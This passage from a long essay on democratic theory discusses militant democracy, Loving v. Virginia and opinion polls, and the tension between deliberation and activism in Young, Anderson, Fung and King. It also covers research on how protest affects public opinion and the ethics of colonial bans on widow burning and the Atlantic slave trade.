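Militant democracy goes further and restricts people who use democratic freedoms to abolish democracy. Karl Loewenstein, a German lawyer who had fled the Nazis, coined the term in 1937. West Germany's Constitutional Court banned a neo-Nazi party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956, and courts then convicted thousands of communists for political activity. In 2017 the court found that the aims of another far-right party, the NPD, were unconstitutional, but declined to ban it because it was too weak to achieve them. That test limits abuse, but a government can still describe a peaceful opponent as an enemy of democracy. A mistaken ban is also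 harder to correct than most mistakes, because it silences some of the people who would argue against it.

All of these devices need people to enforce them. An unamendable clause would have done little in March 1933 to protect deputies from the armed men around them. Waldron likewise thinks that judicial review can't help a minority if nobody outside the minority supports its rights. But he concedes that when the support comes mainly from elites, judges may be able to act on it more safely than elected politicians can.

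### A ruling ahead of opinion

In 1958 Richard Loving, who was white, married Mildred Jeter, who was of Black and Native American descent. A Virginia judge gave them a choice between a year in prison and leaving the state for 25 years. Virginia had adopted the law against their marriage in 1924, when poll taxes and other barriers kept most of its Black citizens from voting, so the ban didn't come from a fair procedure either. In *Loving v. Virginia* (1967), the US Supreme Court unanimously struck down the remaining state bans on interracial marriage.

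Most Americans disapproved of such marriages at the time. Carroll (2007), in *Most Americans Approve of Interracial Marriages*, gives the following percentages who approved in Gallup's polls:

| Year | All adults | White adults | Black adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 4 | 4 | not available |
| 1968 | 20 | 17 | 56 |
| 1978 | 36 | 33 | 66 |
| 1991 | 48 | 44 | 70 |
| 1997 | 64 | 61 | 77 |
| 2007 | 77 | 75 | 85 |

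By 2021 approval had reached 94 per cent, according to Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021). The Court was about thirty years ahead of majority opinion, so couples like the Lovings would have waited a long time if their right to marry had depended on persuading most Americans.

The polls don't show that the ruling changed people's minds. Gallup has no reading between 1958 and 1968, so much of the first rise in approval may have come before the ruling. Approval rose by about 1.6 points a year in that decade and by about 1.5 points a year over the next 39 years. Gallup's *In U.S., 87% Approve of Black-White Marriage, vs. 4% in 1958* (2013) describes the rise as generally linear, with no visible jump to credit to the Court. The civil rights movement, new laws against discrimination and more contact between races were also changing American life in the same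 period. The wording of the question changed too, from "white and colored people" to "whites and non-whites" and later to "blacks and whites".

People can also disapprove of a marriage without wanting it to be illegal. In 1963, four years before the ruling, 38 per cent of white Americans already opposed laws against intermarriage, according to HumanProgress' *Declining racist attitudes*. The Court was still ahead of most white opinion, but by less than the approval figures suggest.

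Some of the later rise came from younger people replacing older ones. But Gallup's *Record-High 86% Approve of Black-White Marriages* (2011) found that approval rose by at least 30 points within each age cohort between 1991 and 2011, so many individuals must have changed their minds. They did so decades after the ruling, and the polls can't separate its effect from other influences. A better test would compare opinion before and after 1967 in states that had bans and states that did not.

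Public opinion also does not always keep moving in the direction of a ruling. After the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide in 2015, support peaked at 71 per cent, then fell to about 65 per cent by May 2026, according to Gallup figures in FOX6 News' *Support for same-sex marriage hits new low, poll shows* (2026).

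## Protest, disruption and the limits of deliberation

While the Lovings' case was on its way to the Supreme Court, other opponents of segregation were boycotting shops, filling jails and sitting at lunch counters that refused to serve them. These are forms of contentious politics, in which people use collective pressure to advance claims that the powerful ignore. Habermas and Cohen want only the better argument to change people's minds, but a shopkeeper who desegregates because a boycott is ruining him is yielding to financial pressure. Much of the campaign that ended legal segregation therefore seems to fail a strict process criterion.

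### An activist argues with a deliberative democrat

The American political theorist Iris Marion Young examined this conflict in her 2001 essay *Activist Challenges to Deliberative Democracy* (published in Portuguese as *Desafios ativistas à democracia deliberativa*, 2014). She imagines a debate between a deliberative democrat and an activist, who both care about justice. The deliberative democrat thinks that people in conflict should reason together until they find terms everyone can accept. The activist thinks that discussion in an unequal society usually favours the powerful, so he prefers pickets, boycotts and sit-ins. He rejects violence against people except in self-defence.

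He first objects to exclusion. Officials and business leaders deliberate all the time, he says, but in private and without most of the people who will live with the results. Many of the protesters in Seattle in 1999 made this complaint about the World Trade Organization, which was meeting there behind closed doors. The deliberative democrat can easily answer this objection. Her ideal requires publicity, accountability and the inclusion of everyone affected, so a closed meeting violates it even if the discussion is courteous, and she may well join the protest outside.

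Opening deliberation to everyone may not be enough to include the people it affects. In 1990 Oregon held 46 community meetings to decide which values should guide its health coverage for poor residents. Fung (2005) reports in *Deliberation Before the Revolution* that 70 per cent of the 1,003 participants worked in health or mental health care, while only 9.4 per cent had no medical insurance. The activist would stay outside and protest on behalf of the people who were missing, while the deliberative democrat would go in and argue for better recruitment. The deliberative democrat's advice seems right for Oregon, because nobody had set out to exclude the poor, and random selection, which Ireland later used for its Assembly, would have removed most of the bias.

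The activist's challenge is harder to answer when others have fixed the agenda in advance. Young describes a county welfare department that invites an anti-poverty group to join an advisory council after the US Congress ended the entitlement to public assistance in 1996. The council may decide where to put welfare offices but not how many to open, and how to run childcare assistance but not who qualifies for it. The group refuses to join and occupies a state office instead. The deliberative democrat calls this counterproductive, since it would be better to help carry out the law as fairly as possible than to harass overworked officials. The activist replies that taking part would lend authority to an unjust policy. Young thinks the deliberative democrat can meet this challenge only by creating forums outside official policy-making, where people can question the institutions themselves. That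 seems correct, but refusing also has a drawback, because somebody will still decide where the offices go and claimants without cars will have to live with the decision.

Finally, the activist charges that power shapes what people find reasonable to say. Americans argue fiercely about poverty, but in Young's view nearly all of them assume that the remedy is to prepare poor people for the labour market. Even a fully inclusive forum might therefore reach a false consensus. The deliberative democrat can reply that exposing a hidden assumption itself contributes to the discussion, and that some versions of the theory already test whether disadvantaged groups can raise issues of their own. Young thinks most versions lack an account of how ideology works. The activist therefore uses films, songs and mockery to interrupt people's habits of thought.

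This last charge is the hardest to answer and the easiest to abuse, because anyone can dismiss an agreement he dislikes as a product of power. An activist who talks only to his supporters also has little chance of finding out that he is wrong. Talisse (2005), in *Deliberativist responses to activist challenges*, defends the deliberative democrat and challenges the activist in turn. Young thinks that democracies need both deliberation and activism, although people can rarely do both at once.

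### Anderson's case for contention

Elizabeth Anderson makes a stronger claim for protest. She argues that it can improve people's moral beliefs, and not only their laws. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Power biases moral judgment. People who benefit from an arrangement tend to think it right, and they can ignore those who would correct them.
2. Argument alone rarely removes the bias, because biased people also decide how to apply the principles they accept.
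3. Contention makes it costly to ignore the oppressed, so the powerful have to give them reasons instead of orders.
4. The oppressed must take part themselves. Their conduct is evidence against the prejudices about them, and they are demanding an answer that is owed to them.
5. So moral beliefs are more likely to be sound when they have been through such a contest.

*Moral bias and corrective practices* (Anderson, 2015) takes its main evidence from the United States. White abolitionists appealed to the Golden Rule and to the equality of all people before God, but these arguments settled little because both sides accepted the principles and disagreed about how they applied. A slaveholder could accept the Golden Rule and say that if he were a slave, he would want a kind master. Frederick Douglass was harder to explain away. He had escaped from slavery in 1838, and his speeches refuted the claim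 that Black people were unfit for freedom.

Anderson's British evidence concerns what happened after emancipation. According to Fuerstein's summary in *Democratic Experiments*, defenders of slavery had predicted that freed people would work only as much as they needed to survive, partly because they thought Black people were naturally lazy. Emancipation tested this prediction, and wages turned out to be enough to get people to work. But the result still needed interpreting. Jamaica's sugar output fell sharply after full emancipation in 1838, as many freed people chose to farm their own plots, and planters called the experiment a failure. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014) treats freed people's resistance to the terms of plantation work as part of the evidence, because it helped shape what others understood freedom to mean.

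Historians would dispute parts of this. Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, attributes the timing of the British campaign to the American Revolution and its aftermath, and to a small group who set out in the late 1780s to persuade the authorities. An essay from The Open University describes British abolitionism as a movement "from above" that had little connection with the experiences of former slaves. That description understates what enslaved people did. Tens of thousands of them rose in Jamaica at Christmas 1831, and Parliament voted to abolish slavery less than two years later. But Britain also provides evidence that argument can work. By the 1830s about a fifth of the population over 15 had signed a petition against slavery, and most of them had never met a slave or faced a revolt. Anderson's second step is most plausible if limited to people who had something to lose.

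Another objection is that her method offers nothing to those who cannot protest. If moral progress always required resistance by the victims, there could be no progress in how people treat animals, infants or later generations. Yet many countries have laws against cruelty to animals. Robert Garner, a political theorist, argues in *Animal Rights and the Deliberative Turn in Democratic Theory* (2019) that critics have underestimated what deliberation can do for animals, partly because the philosophical case for animal rights relies so heavily on rational argument.

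The objection refutes the claim that victims must always take part, but not the weaker claim that bias lasts longer when they can't. The weaker claim fits the facts about animals fairly well. Many countries that punish people for beating a dog allow farmers to keep hens in cages, and many people benefit from cheap eggs. Advocates can speak for the hens, but the hens can't demand a justification from the people who eat the eggs.

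### Fung's scale and King's tension

If pressure is sometimes acceptable, there should be a limit on how much. Archon Fung, a political scientist at Harvard, models his answer on civil disobedience, in which people who respect the law break it openly to correct a serious injustice. He thinks that someone who believes in deliberation may depart from it for the sake of deliberation, under four principles:

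- **Fidelity.** She puts up with some bad decisions, because she expects deliberation to do better than the alternatives over time, and she aims to improve institutions without overthrowing them.
- **Charity.** She assumes that her opponents will discuss the matter in good faith until they show that they won't.
- **Exhaustion.** She tries persuasion before she tries pressure.
- **Proportionality.** The further her opponents reject deliberation and the values behind it, the more pressure she may use.

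So if poor residents are missing from a meeting because nobody recruited them, she should recruit them. If officials refuse to discuss the matter, she may organise demonstrations and, as a last resort, break the law. If no amount of pressure could bring about a fair discussion, Fung says that her special obligations no longer apply and she may use any tactic that ordinary political ethics allows.

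Fung's main example is a 21-day sit-in at Harvard in 2001, when students occupied administrative offices to demand that the university pay all its workers at least $10.25 an hour. The president, Neil Rudenstine, objected that coercion had no place in a university, which should decide things by discussion. Fung replies that Harvard had not been deciding wages by discussion. A committee of three administrators and five professors, with no students or hourly workers, had studied the question and found Harvard's pay fair and competitive. After the sit-in, the university appointed a new committee that included four students and three union members. It found that the pay and contracting practices for low-paid workers fell short of what a good employer should offer, and recommended higher wages. The sit-in led to both higher wages and a better discussion, though Fung admits that the students mainly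 wanted the higher wages.

Martin Luther King Jr. had defended a similar view in his *Letter from Birmingham Jail*, written in April 1963 after eight white clergymen called the city's protests untimely and urged negotiation. King agreed that negotiation was the aim. He described four steps in a nonviolent campaign: establishing the facts, negotiating, preparing oneself to accept blows without striking back, and only then taking direct action. In Birmingham, Black leaders had negotiated with local merchants, who promised to take down their segregation signs but mostly did not. Direct action was meant to "create such a crisis and foster such a tension" that the city could no longer refuse to negotiate. King denied that protesters caused the tension, which he said already existed beneath the surface.

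In May, after police had turned dogs and fire hoses on marching schoolchildren, the city's business leaders agreed to desegregate lunch counters and fitting rooms and to hire more Black workers. The campaign fits Fung's principles closely but also exposes a weakness in them. Fung mainly measures whether opponents refuse to deliberate, and some opponents are happy to talk for years. King wrote that the word "wait" had almost always meant "never". Fung can count endless delay as a disguised refusal, but somebody has to judge when talk has become delay, and in practice that will be the protesters.

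### Whether pressure abandons the process criterion

The boycott could make a Birmingham shopkeeper serve Black customers, and it could make him listen to them. Serving them is a matter of conduct, so the customers did not have to wait for his sincere agreement before pressuring him, just as the victim of an attack does not have to wait for the attacker's agreement before resisting.

Whether his values change in an acceptable way depends on what happens next. Suppose he sits down with Black negotiators, has to answer arguments he had always been able to ignore, and comes to think segregation was wrong. The boycott forced him to negotiate, but he could have kept his old opinion. This change of values meets the process criterion because he is better informed than before and no less able to refuse. If his neighbours instead threaten to ruin anybody who voices a doubt about integration, he may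 end up saying the right things, but the threats have replaced his own judgment.

Judging the Birmingham protest also requires looking at the discussion it interrupted. Black residents who spoke against segregation risked their jobs and sometimes their lives, since white supremacists had been bombing activists' homes for years. White residents had formed their views of segregation in a discussion in which threats had silenced most of the opposition. Disruption is a kind of force, but it improves the process when it makes such a discussion more open.

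This defence must be available even to people whose cause one opposes. Anti-abortion protesters who blockaded American clinics in the 1980s also believed that ordinary politics ignored the party with most at stake. Someone who judges by process can't allow the sit-in and condemn the blockade simply because desegregation was right. She can point out that opponents of abortion could vote and were arguing their case in every legislature, while officials in Alabama kept most Black residents off the electoral rolls. She can add that the blockades were designed to stop women from reaching a doctor, which opens no discussion. These are real differences, but a protester who regards abortion as killing will say that he too is pulling an attacker off a victim. The argument is then about whether he is right about abortion, which no account of process can settle.

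### Emancipation by war

American slavery ended through war, not through a negotiation forced by protest. About four million people were enslaved in the United States in 1860, and at least 620,000 soldiers died before the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in 1865. Many enslaved people took part by escaping to Union lines, and about 180,000 Black men served in the Union army. Slaveholders had shown no willingness to deliberate about slavery with the people they enslaved, and several Southern states had made circulating abolitionist writing a crime.

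The slaves' claim to freedom justified the use of force whether or not slaveholders changed their minds, and most did not. In 1865 and 1866 Southern legislatures passed "Black Codes", which restricted where freed people could work and let courts hire out those convicted of vagrancy as forced labour. Congress responded with Reconstruction, during which federal troops enforced new constitutional guarantees of equal protection and of the vote regardless of race. Black men voted in large numbers, and many won public office. In 1877 the federal government stopped using troops to protect the last Reconstruction governments in the South. Over the next three decades white politicians removed Black voters from the rolls, even though the Fifteenth Amendment still forbade denying the vote because of race. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and about 1,300 in 1904.

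The history of Reconstruction does not clearly show that a forced change lasts only if values change with it. The legal ownership of people never returned, although the leasing of convicts to private employers came close to it in places. Reconstruction was also reversed by force. Armed groups such as the Ku Klux Klan and the White League killed Black voters and officeholders in states where Black people were half the population or more, and those voters had not changed their minds about equality. The end of Reconstruction therefore shows what happened when the government stopped enforcing the law against a well-armed minority or near-majority. It is poor evidence about what Southerners as a whole would have accepted in a free vote.

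Fuerstein thinks that law can change values if it stays in force long enough. His example is the desegregation of schools after *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), which American officials carried out against massive opposition that faded only over many years. Building on John Dewey, he argues that new rules bring people into new relationships, which change what they feel when others are wronged, and that their moral beliefs then change too. Reconstruction was a limited trial of this idea, since it lasted only about twelve years and left most white and Black Southerners living, worshipping and going to school apart. As with the *Loving* ruling, though, the effect of desegregation law is hard to separate from that of the civil rights movement.

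### What protest does to opinion

In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), the political scientist Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972, comparing places and periods with more and less protest. According to PoliSciData, he found that nonviolent protest increased news coverage favourable to civil rights, especially when police or vigilantes attacked the protesters. Nonviolent protest was also associated with a rise of 1.6 to 2.5 per cent in the Democratic share of the presidential vote in nearby counties. When protesters started the violence, news coverage and politicians' speeches shifted towards crime and order.

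Cause and effect are hard to separate here, because riots may break out in places where white voters were already moving right. Wasow used the weather to address this problem for 1968. Riots broke out in many cities in the days after King's assassination that April, but heavy rain kept people indoors in some places. Since rain in April shouldn't otherwise affect how people vote in November, he could attribute differences in the vote between wet and dry places to the riots. He estimated that violent protest moved between 1.5 and 7.9 per cent of white voters towards the Republicans, which may have been enough to decide the election. That is a wide range, and the political scientist Ryan Enos warned in the Stanford Social Innovation Review against applying the results to the present, since the riots of the 1960s were far more destructive than recent ones and racial politics has changed.

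Votes are an indirect measure of moral beliefs. *The Persistent Effect of U.S. Civil Rights Protests on Political Attitudes* (Soumyajit Mazumder, 2018) uses a more direct one, surveys of more than 150,000 people taken decades later. White people in counties that had seen civil rights protests in the 1960s expressed less racial resentment and more support for affirmative action than white people elsewhere. If the protests caused this, their effect on values lasted decades. But organisers didn't choose their locations at random, and the counties they chose may already have been more liberal or become so for other reasons. Biggs, Barrie and Andrews (2020) dispute the causal claim for similar reasons.

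Experiments avoid that problem, although they measure only short-term reactions. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff report six experiments in which participants learned about protesters who used moderate tactics or extreme ones, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property. Extreme tactics reduced support for the movement in all six experiments and support for its cause in five. The effect was similar for movements for animal rights, against abortion and against Donald Trump, and it depended little on participants' politics. Participants thought the extreme tactics immoral and identified less with the protesters who used them.

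The dilemma is that the same tactics attract attention, which a movement needs if the powerful are ignoring it. A disliked group may also help a milder one. When Just Stop Oil blocked London's orbital motorway in November 2022, Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people before and after. They reported in *Nature Sustainability* (2024) that support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from about 50 to 53 per cent, with a larger rise among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. Support for climate policies did not measurably change.

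## Colonial bans on widow burning and the slave trade

The protesters in Birmingham wanted to change a country they belonged to. The British officials who banned widow burning in Bengal ruled a population that had never chosen them, and the naval officers who chased slave ships off Africa and Brazil were policing foreigners. The two criteria conflict over both campaigns. Four facts about each case affect how much weight it can bear:

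- whether the ban changed people's conduct or their values
- who inside the society already wanted the change
- whether it would have come anyway
- what else the power that imposed it gained

### Counting the widows

Sati (the British wrote "suttee") is the burning of a Hindu widow with her husband's body or, later, with something that had belonged to him. The East India Company, which governed Bengal for Britain, at first tried to regulate it. Police had orders to attend every burning and to stop it if the widow was a child, pregnant, unwilling or drugged, according to EBSCO's *British Abolish Suttee in India*. Officials began counting burnings in 1815 and recorded 6,632 over the next ten years, all but 635 of them in Bengal, according to Pillai (2025), *sati was real but it was also great propaganda*.

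The counts are unreliable. In 1824 the police reached only 255 of the 335 burnings recorded in fifteen districts, and a former governor-general, Lord Hastings, suspected that many others never came to a magistrate's notice. The recorded number fell by 54 between 1827 and 1828, to 463. Lord William Bentinck, the governor-general who imposed the ban, was unsure how to interpret the fall. He writes in *Rationale for banning Sati 1829* that fewer husbands may have died because there was less disease. Pressure from European officials may also have led the police to prevent burnings or to leave them out of the returns.

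Sati was rare, even if the true figures were much higher. Yang (1987), in *The Many Faces Of Sati In The Early Nineteenth Century*, starts from an official estimate that one in 33 of the Bengal Presidency's 50 million people died each year. That would have widowed about 250,000 Hindu women a year. About 600 of them, or 0.2 per cent, died by sati. In Hughli, one of the worst districts, he puts the share at 0.7 per cent.

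According to Yang, almost half of these women were 50 or older. One woman, Lugnee, was 90 when she burned herself, 25 years after her husband's death. Many were poor, and in 1823 just over half came from the Sudras, the lowest of the four main caste groups, although people usually thought of sati as a high-caste custom. Families regarded widows as unlucky and expensive to keep, and Yang concludes that many of them saw death as an escape from certain misery. If so, their wish to die was an extreme adaptive preference.

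Other widows had no choice, and some relatives stood to gain from their deaths. Bengal's legal tradition let a widow inherit the use of some of her husband's land, and some scholars think this is why sati was more common there. World History Commons' *Long Teaching Module* contrasts this explanation with Yang's finding that poorer widows also burned, in districts where property was probably not a factor.

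### A ban that a reformer advised against

Some Hindus had been attacking sati for more than a decade. The best known was Rammohan Roy, a Bengali scholar and religious reformer, who argued in pamphlets from 1818 that Hindu scripture preferred a widow to live an austere life. But when Bentinck consulted him, Roy advised against a public ban. He thought the police could suppress the practice quietly by making it difficult. He expected a ban to convince Hindus that the English had tolerated their religion while fighting for power, had broken their word after winning it, and would force Christianity on them next.

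Bentinck was mainly worried about the army, so he sent a circular to 49 officers. Twenty-four favoured immediate public suppression, only five opposed any interference, and most of the rest wanted sati ended by less direct means. Bentinck granted that an indirect approach had made sense when Britain had powerful neighbours, but "now that we are supreme" he preferred an open prohibition. Roy had predicted that Hindus would see the ban this way, as something Britain did once it was supreme.

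Regulation XVII of 4 December 1829, whose main clauses appear in *Bentinck’s Minute on Sati*, made anyone who helped to burn a widow guilty of culpable homicide, even if she was willing or had asked for help. Courts could sentence to death anyone who had used force or had burned a woman too drugged to exercise her will. The News Minute's *The unapologetic combativeness of 1829 Sati regulation* points out that the regulation was stricter than anything Roy had proposed.

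In January 1830 orthodox Hindus in Calcutta petitioned Bentinck against the ban. The *Petition of the orthodox Hindu community of Calcutta against the Suttee Regulation* complained that certain people had claimed to speak for the city's Hindus and misrepresented them. According to World History Commons's introduction to the text, the petitioners held that custom and scripture supported sati and that widows went to the pyre willingly. Radhakanta Deb, a Calcutta landowner, founded an association to fight the ban, and the association appealed to the Privy Council in London. Roy, who had travelled to England, supported the ban there despite his earlier advice. The Council rejected the appeal in 1832.

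The petitioners had a fair complaint about process, but they were men, and they were speaking for widows too.

The ban changed conduct much faster than it changed values. Police reports suggest that burnings soon fell to one or two a year in districts that once had many more, though Yang warns that officials stopped counting systematically once sati was illegal. Little persuasion was necessary. In the district of Jessore, burnings fell from 30 in 1824 to 16 in 1825, three in 1826 and none in the next two years because a magistrate had used threats that he had no legal authority to make. Many people went on admiring sati, and when a Brahman widow burned in Bihar in 1927, a crowd of about 5,000 cheered her.

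Sati might have declined without the ban. Bentinck wrote that if education were already turning people against it, interfering with that gradual change would be unwise, but he saw such a change only among the upper classes of Calcutta. He was arguing for a ban, so his account isn't decisive. Still, at the recorded rate for 1828, more than 4,000 widows would have died during another ten years of waiting for opinion to change.

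Bentinck said openly that he wanted the government to have the credit for an act that would "wash out a foul stain upon British rule". The government got that credit, and for the next century defenders of the empire cited the ban as proof that India needed British government.

### The widows' place in the debate

In *Contentious Traditions*, the historian Lata Mani argues that the women who burned were marginal to the debate about them. In her account, officials, missionaries and elite Indian men used the debate to argue over what counted as Hindu tradition, what place ritual had in religion, and how far a colonial state should interfere, and the women took no part.

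Bentinck's minute supports her. In it he reported the views of judges, police superintendents, army officers, a British scholar of Sanskrit and Roy, but not those of any widow. He also agreed with the scholar that arguing that sati was not essentially part of Hinduism was a dangerous evasion, since what mattered was what Hindus believed. Yet he opened the regulation he issued a month later by declaring that Hinduism nowhere makes sati an imperative duty. The two statements are compatible, but the second moved the public argument from what happened to widows to what the texts required.

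Mani sees the same pattern in a modern case. In 1985 India's Supreme Court upheld a divorced Muslim woman's claim to maintenance from her former husband. In *Multiple Mediations*, Mani recalls that the dispute that followed was about the interpretation of scripture and the autonomy of the Muslim minority.

Spivak's *Can the Subaltern Speak?* (1988) condenses the British justification into the sentence "White men are saving brown women from brown men" and sets it against the reply of Indian traditionalists that the women wanted to die. Each side claimed to know what the widow wanted. Spivak does not defend widow burning, but she doubts that anyone can now recover the widow's own view from records that other people wrote.

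This is a real fault in the process, however good the result. That doesn't mean Bentinck should have delayed the ban to consult widows, because a woman whose relatives are tying her to a pyre needs help at once. Consulting them would have mattered more for what came after the ban. If Yang is right about their poverty, many would probably have asked for food, property and the freedom to remarry. The regulation offered none of these. An 1856 act allowed Hindu widows to remarry, but those who did lost what they had inherited from their husbands.

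The willing widow is the hardest case for the ban's defenders. She had asked for help in dying, so they can't say they were protecting her from an attacker. They can still argue that officials had no reliable way to distinguish consent from family pressure, that the relatives who vouched for her consent might profit from her death, and that nobody could correct a mistake afterwards. The law also punished those who lit the fire, not the widow. These are good reasons for a general rule, though some old women who had made up their minds lost a choice they wanted.

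### Deorala, 1987

On 4 September 1987 Roop Kanwar, who was 18 and had been married for about eight months, burned to death on her husband's pyre in the village of Deorala in Rajasthan. Her in-laws said she had chosen to die. Others said people had drugged her or forced her back when she tried to escape. Large crowds came to honour her as a goddess, while women's groups marched in protest.

India's parliament responded with the Commission of Sati (Prevention) Act, which came into force in March 1988. The opening of its preamble repeats Bentinck's almost word for word. Anyone who abets a sati can be sentenced to death or life imprisonment, again whether or not the widow was willing. The act goes further than Bentinck's by punishing attempted sati, so the state can prosecute a woman whom the police have pulled from the pyre. It also punishes "glorification", such as holding a ceremony or building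 a temple in honour of a sati, with one to seven years in prison.

The first addition is hard to defend if the widow is the victim. The second targets what people revere, so preventing a killing doesn't justify it directly. Its supporters can plausibly say that the money and prestige of a sati shrine encourage families to produce another sati, but the state then has to show that a particular ceremony carries that risk. Courts have convicted hardly anyone over Deorala. In 1996 they acquitted the people accused of her murder, and in 2024 they acquitted the last eight defendants accused of glorifying her death.

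This time the legislators were Indians whom women had helped to elect, and Indian feminists had campaigned for action. Few of those who passed the act would have accepted Bentinck's right to rule, but they agreed with him about sati.

### Suppressing the Atlantic slave trade

British ships carried 52 per cent of the enslaved people taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805. Parliament banned the trade in 1807, after abolitionists had campaigned for two decades. Other countries' traders could take over the business, so Britain began trying to stop them too.

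Britain began with treaties that let its navy search foreign ships. It paid for some of them, and by 1853 it had given Spain about £1.1 million and Portugal about £2.9 million. Courts with judges from Britain and the other treaty country then decided whether a captured ship was a slave ship. Under the early treaties the navy could seize a ship only if there were captives on board, so a captain about to be caught had a reason to throw them into the sea. From 1835 Britain negotiated "equipment clauses", under which shackles or an unusually large supply of water and rice were enough evidence to seize a ship.

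The patrols captured about 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), but they had only a modest effect on the overall trade. Kaufmann and Pape's *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* estimates that an average of 525,000 people were shipped per decade between 1811 and 1850. On these figures, more than ten people crossed the Atlantic as slaves for each one the navy freed.

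By the 1840s most enslaved Africans shipped across the Atlantic were going to Brazil, which had outlawed the trade in 1831 but rarely enforced its law. When Brazil's search treaty with Britain lapsed in 1845, Parliament passed the Aberdeen Act, which let the navy seize Brazilian slave ships and British courts try them without Brazil's agreement. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships at anchor. Brazil passed a new law against the trade that September and enforced it. Imports fell from more than 50,000 people in 1849 to about 3,000 in 1851. Cuba, the last large market, closed in 1867, also under British pressure.

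Brazil's government had some reasons of its own to end the trade. Ministers worried about slave revolts and planters' debts to the slave traders, and a few politicians had long opposed the trade. Historians disagree about how much these reasons mattered. Since the government had left a similar law unenforced for nineteen years, it seems unlikely to have acted in 1850 without the warships. Slaveholders had not changed their values either. They bought slaves from other parts of Brazil instead, and slavery remained legal until 1888.

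The wider claim that the trade would have died out with the rise of industry is also doubtful. Martinez, in *Slave Trade on Trial*, thinks the evidence shows that people who had come to see the trade as a violation of human rights deliberately destroyed it. Kaufmann and Pape likewise report that historians have discredited the theory that West Indian slavery was already in decline. Traders shipped 771,000 people in the 1790s, close to the highest number for any decade.

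### What it cost and what happened to the freed

Kaufmann and Pape call Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. They estimate that about 5,000 Britons died in it, mostly from disease, and that it cost an average of 1.8 per cent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. By comparison, rich countries' untied development aid averaged 0.23 per cent of national product between 1975 and 1996.

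Of the 1.8 per cent of national income, ships, courts and diplomacy accounted for only 0.05. The larger parts were the profits Britain gave up by leaving the slave trade, at 0.55, and the exports it no longer sold to its West Indian colonies, at 0.54. It makes sense to count these losses when explaining why Britain acted, because giving up income is a sacrifice whatever its source. They are weaker evidence of generosity, since a thief who stops stealing also loses income, but income he had no right to. Kaufmann and Pape also portray many of the abolitionists as religious Dissenters, rather than as selfless cosmopolitans, who wanted above all to purge their own country of corruption.

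Many of the people the navy rescued had only limited freedom afterwards. Nobody asked them where they wanted to go, just as nobody had asked the widows of Bengal what they wanted. The navy landed most of them at Freetown in Sierra Leone, far from their homes. Officials there enlisted some of the men as soldiers and bound many others to employers as apprentices, for up to fourteen years under the act of 1807. Britain later sent tens of thousands to the West Indies as indentured labourers, often with little real choice. In Cuba and Brazil, officials hired out freed Africans to employers who often treated them as slaves. Some did much better. Samuel Ajayi Crowther, whom the navy took off a Portuguese slave ship in 1822, became the first African Anglican bishop.

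### From patrols to conquest

Rescue at sea gave Britain no territory beyond a few coastal bases, but some officials thought the trade would continue until they stopped it on land. In December 1851 the navy attacked Lagos, a major slave port. It drove out the ruler, Kosoko, and restored his uncle Akitoye, whom Kosoko had deposed. Akitoye was Britain's ally in Lagos, but he also wanted the throne, and he had promised to end the trade in return for British help. He signed a treaty to that effect within days. Slave exports from the port soon ended. Palm oil exports grew and British merchants profited from them, but many of the people who produced and carried the oil were slaves. In 1861 Britain annexed Lagos, giving the suppression of the slave trade as a reason, and it later became a base for expansion into what is now Nigeria.

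Lagos might have given up exporting slaves anyway, since its main customers, in Brazil, had stopped buying the year before the attack. That makes the attack harder to justify as a rescue, and makes the annexation ten years later look more like a commercial and strategic decision.

### Abolition that hardly abolished

Around 1900, between 1 million and 2.5 million people were slaves in the Sokoto Caliphate, a Muslim state in what is now northern Nigeria. Frederick Lugard, a British officer and administrator, completed the conquest of the caliphate in 1903, and British officials cited slave raiding as one justification. The historians Paul Lovejoy and Jan Hogendorn describe what followed in *Slow Death for Slavery* (1993). Lugard's government stopped the raids, ended the legal recognition of slavery and declared that children born after March 1901 were free, but it did not free existing slaves.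 Thousands fled during the conquest, and officials, worried about the harvest, tried to keep the rest where they were. They made it hard for runaways to get land and expected slaves to buy their freedom through the Islamic courts. Slavery did not become fully illegal until 1936.

Lugard had an obvious motive. The slaves who fled had shown that they wanted to leave, but he had too few officials to govern directly, so he depended on the emirs and their aristocracy to rule, and they owned many of the slaves.

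Slavery in Mauritania has outlasted several abolitions. France outlawed slave trading throughout French West Africa in 1905, but its administrators mostly left slavery alone in Mauritania, where they too relied on the leading families. The independent state abolished slavery in 1981, later than any other country, and made slaveholding a crime only in 2007. Foreign pressure played a part, but so did El Hor, a movement that descendants of slaves founded in 1978. Human rights groups still report people who work without pay for the family that owned their parents. Some lack the land or schooling they would need to leave, and some were taught from childhood that God requires them to obey.

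These bans more likely failed because they were hard to enforce than because values hadn't changed. Values hadn't changed much in Bengal in 1829 either, yet the burnings fell quickly. Bentinck was suppressing a practice that affected perhaps one widow in 500 and on which nobody's livelihood depended, whereas Lugard and the French would have had to ruin the people through whom they governed. Changed values might have made abolition easier, but neither colonial government ever tried serious enforcement with land for the people it freed.

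### Rescue and pretext

The best argument for all these interventions is that rescuing someone doesn't require the wrongdoer's consent, just as police don't need an attacker's consent to stop an attack. The same reasoning largely answers Brazil's complaint that the Aberdeen Act violated its sovereignty. A country's right to govern itself protects its people's power to decide their common affairs, and the Africans whom traders had kidnapped and brought there had no part in those decisions. If a society includes its slaves, it also isn't quite right to say that outsiders imposed abolition on the whole society.

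Critics answer that abolition gave Europeans a pretext for taking over Africa. In 1890 the colonial powers agreed in Brussels on measures against the African slave trade that included European administration, railways and armed stations in the interior, so conquest could be presented as humanitarian work. *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021) traces how the naval campaign against the slave trade produced a new idea of military intervention to enforce humanitarian norms, and how abolitionism became a guide to "civilisational" action.

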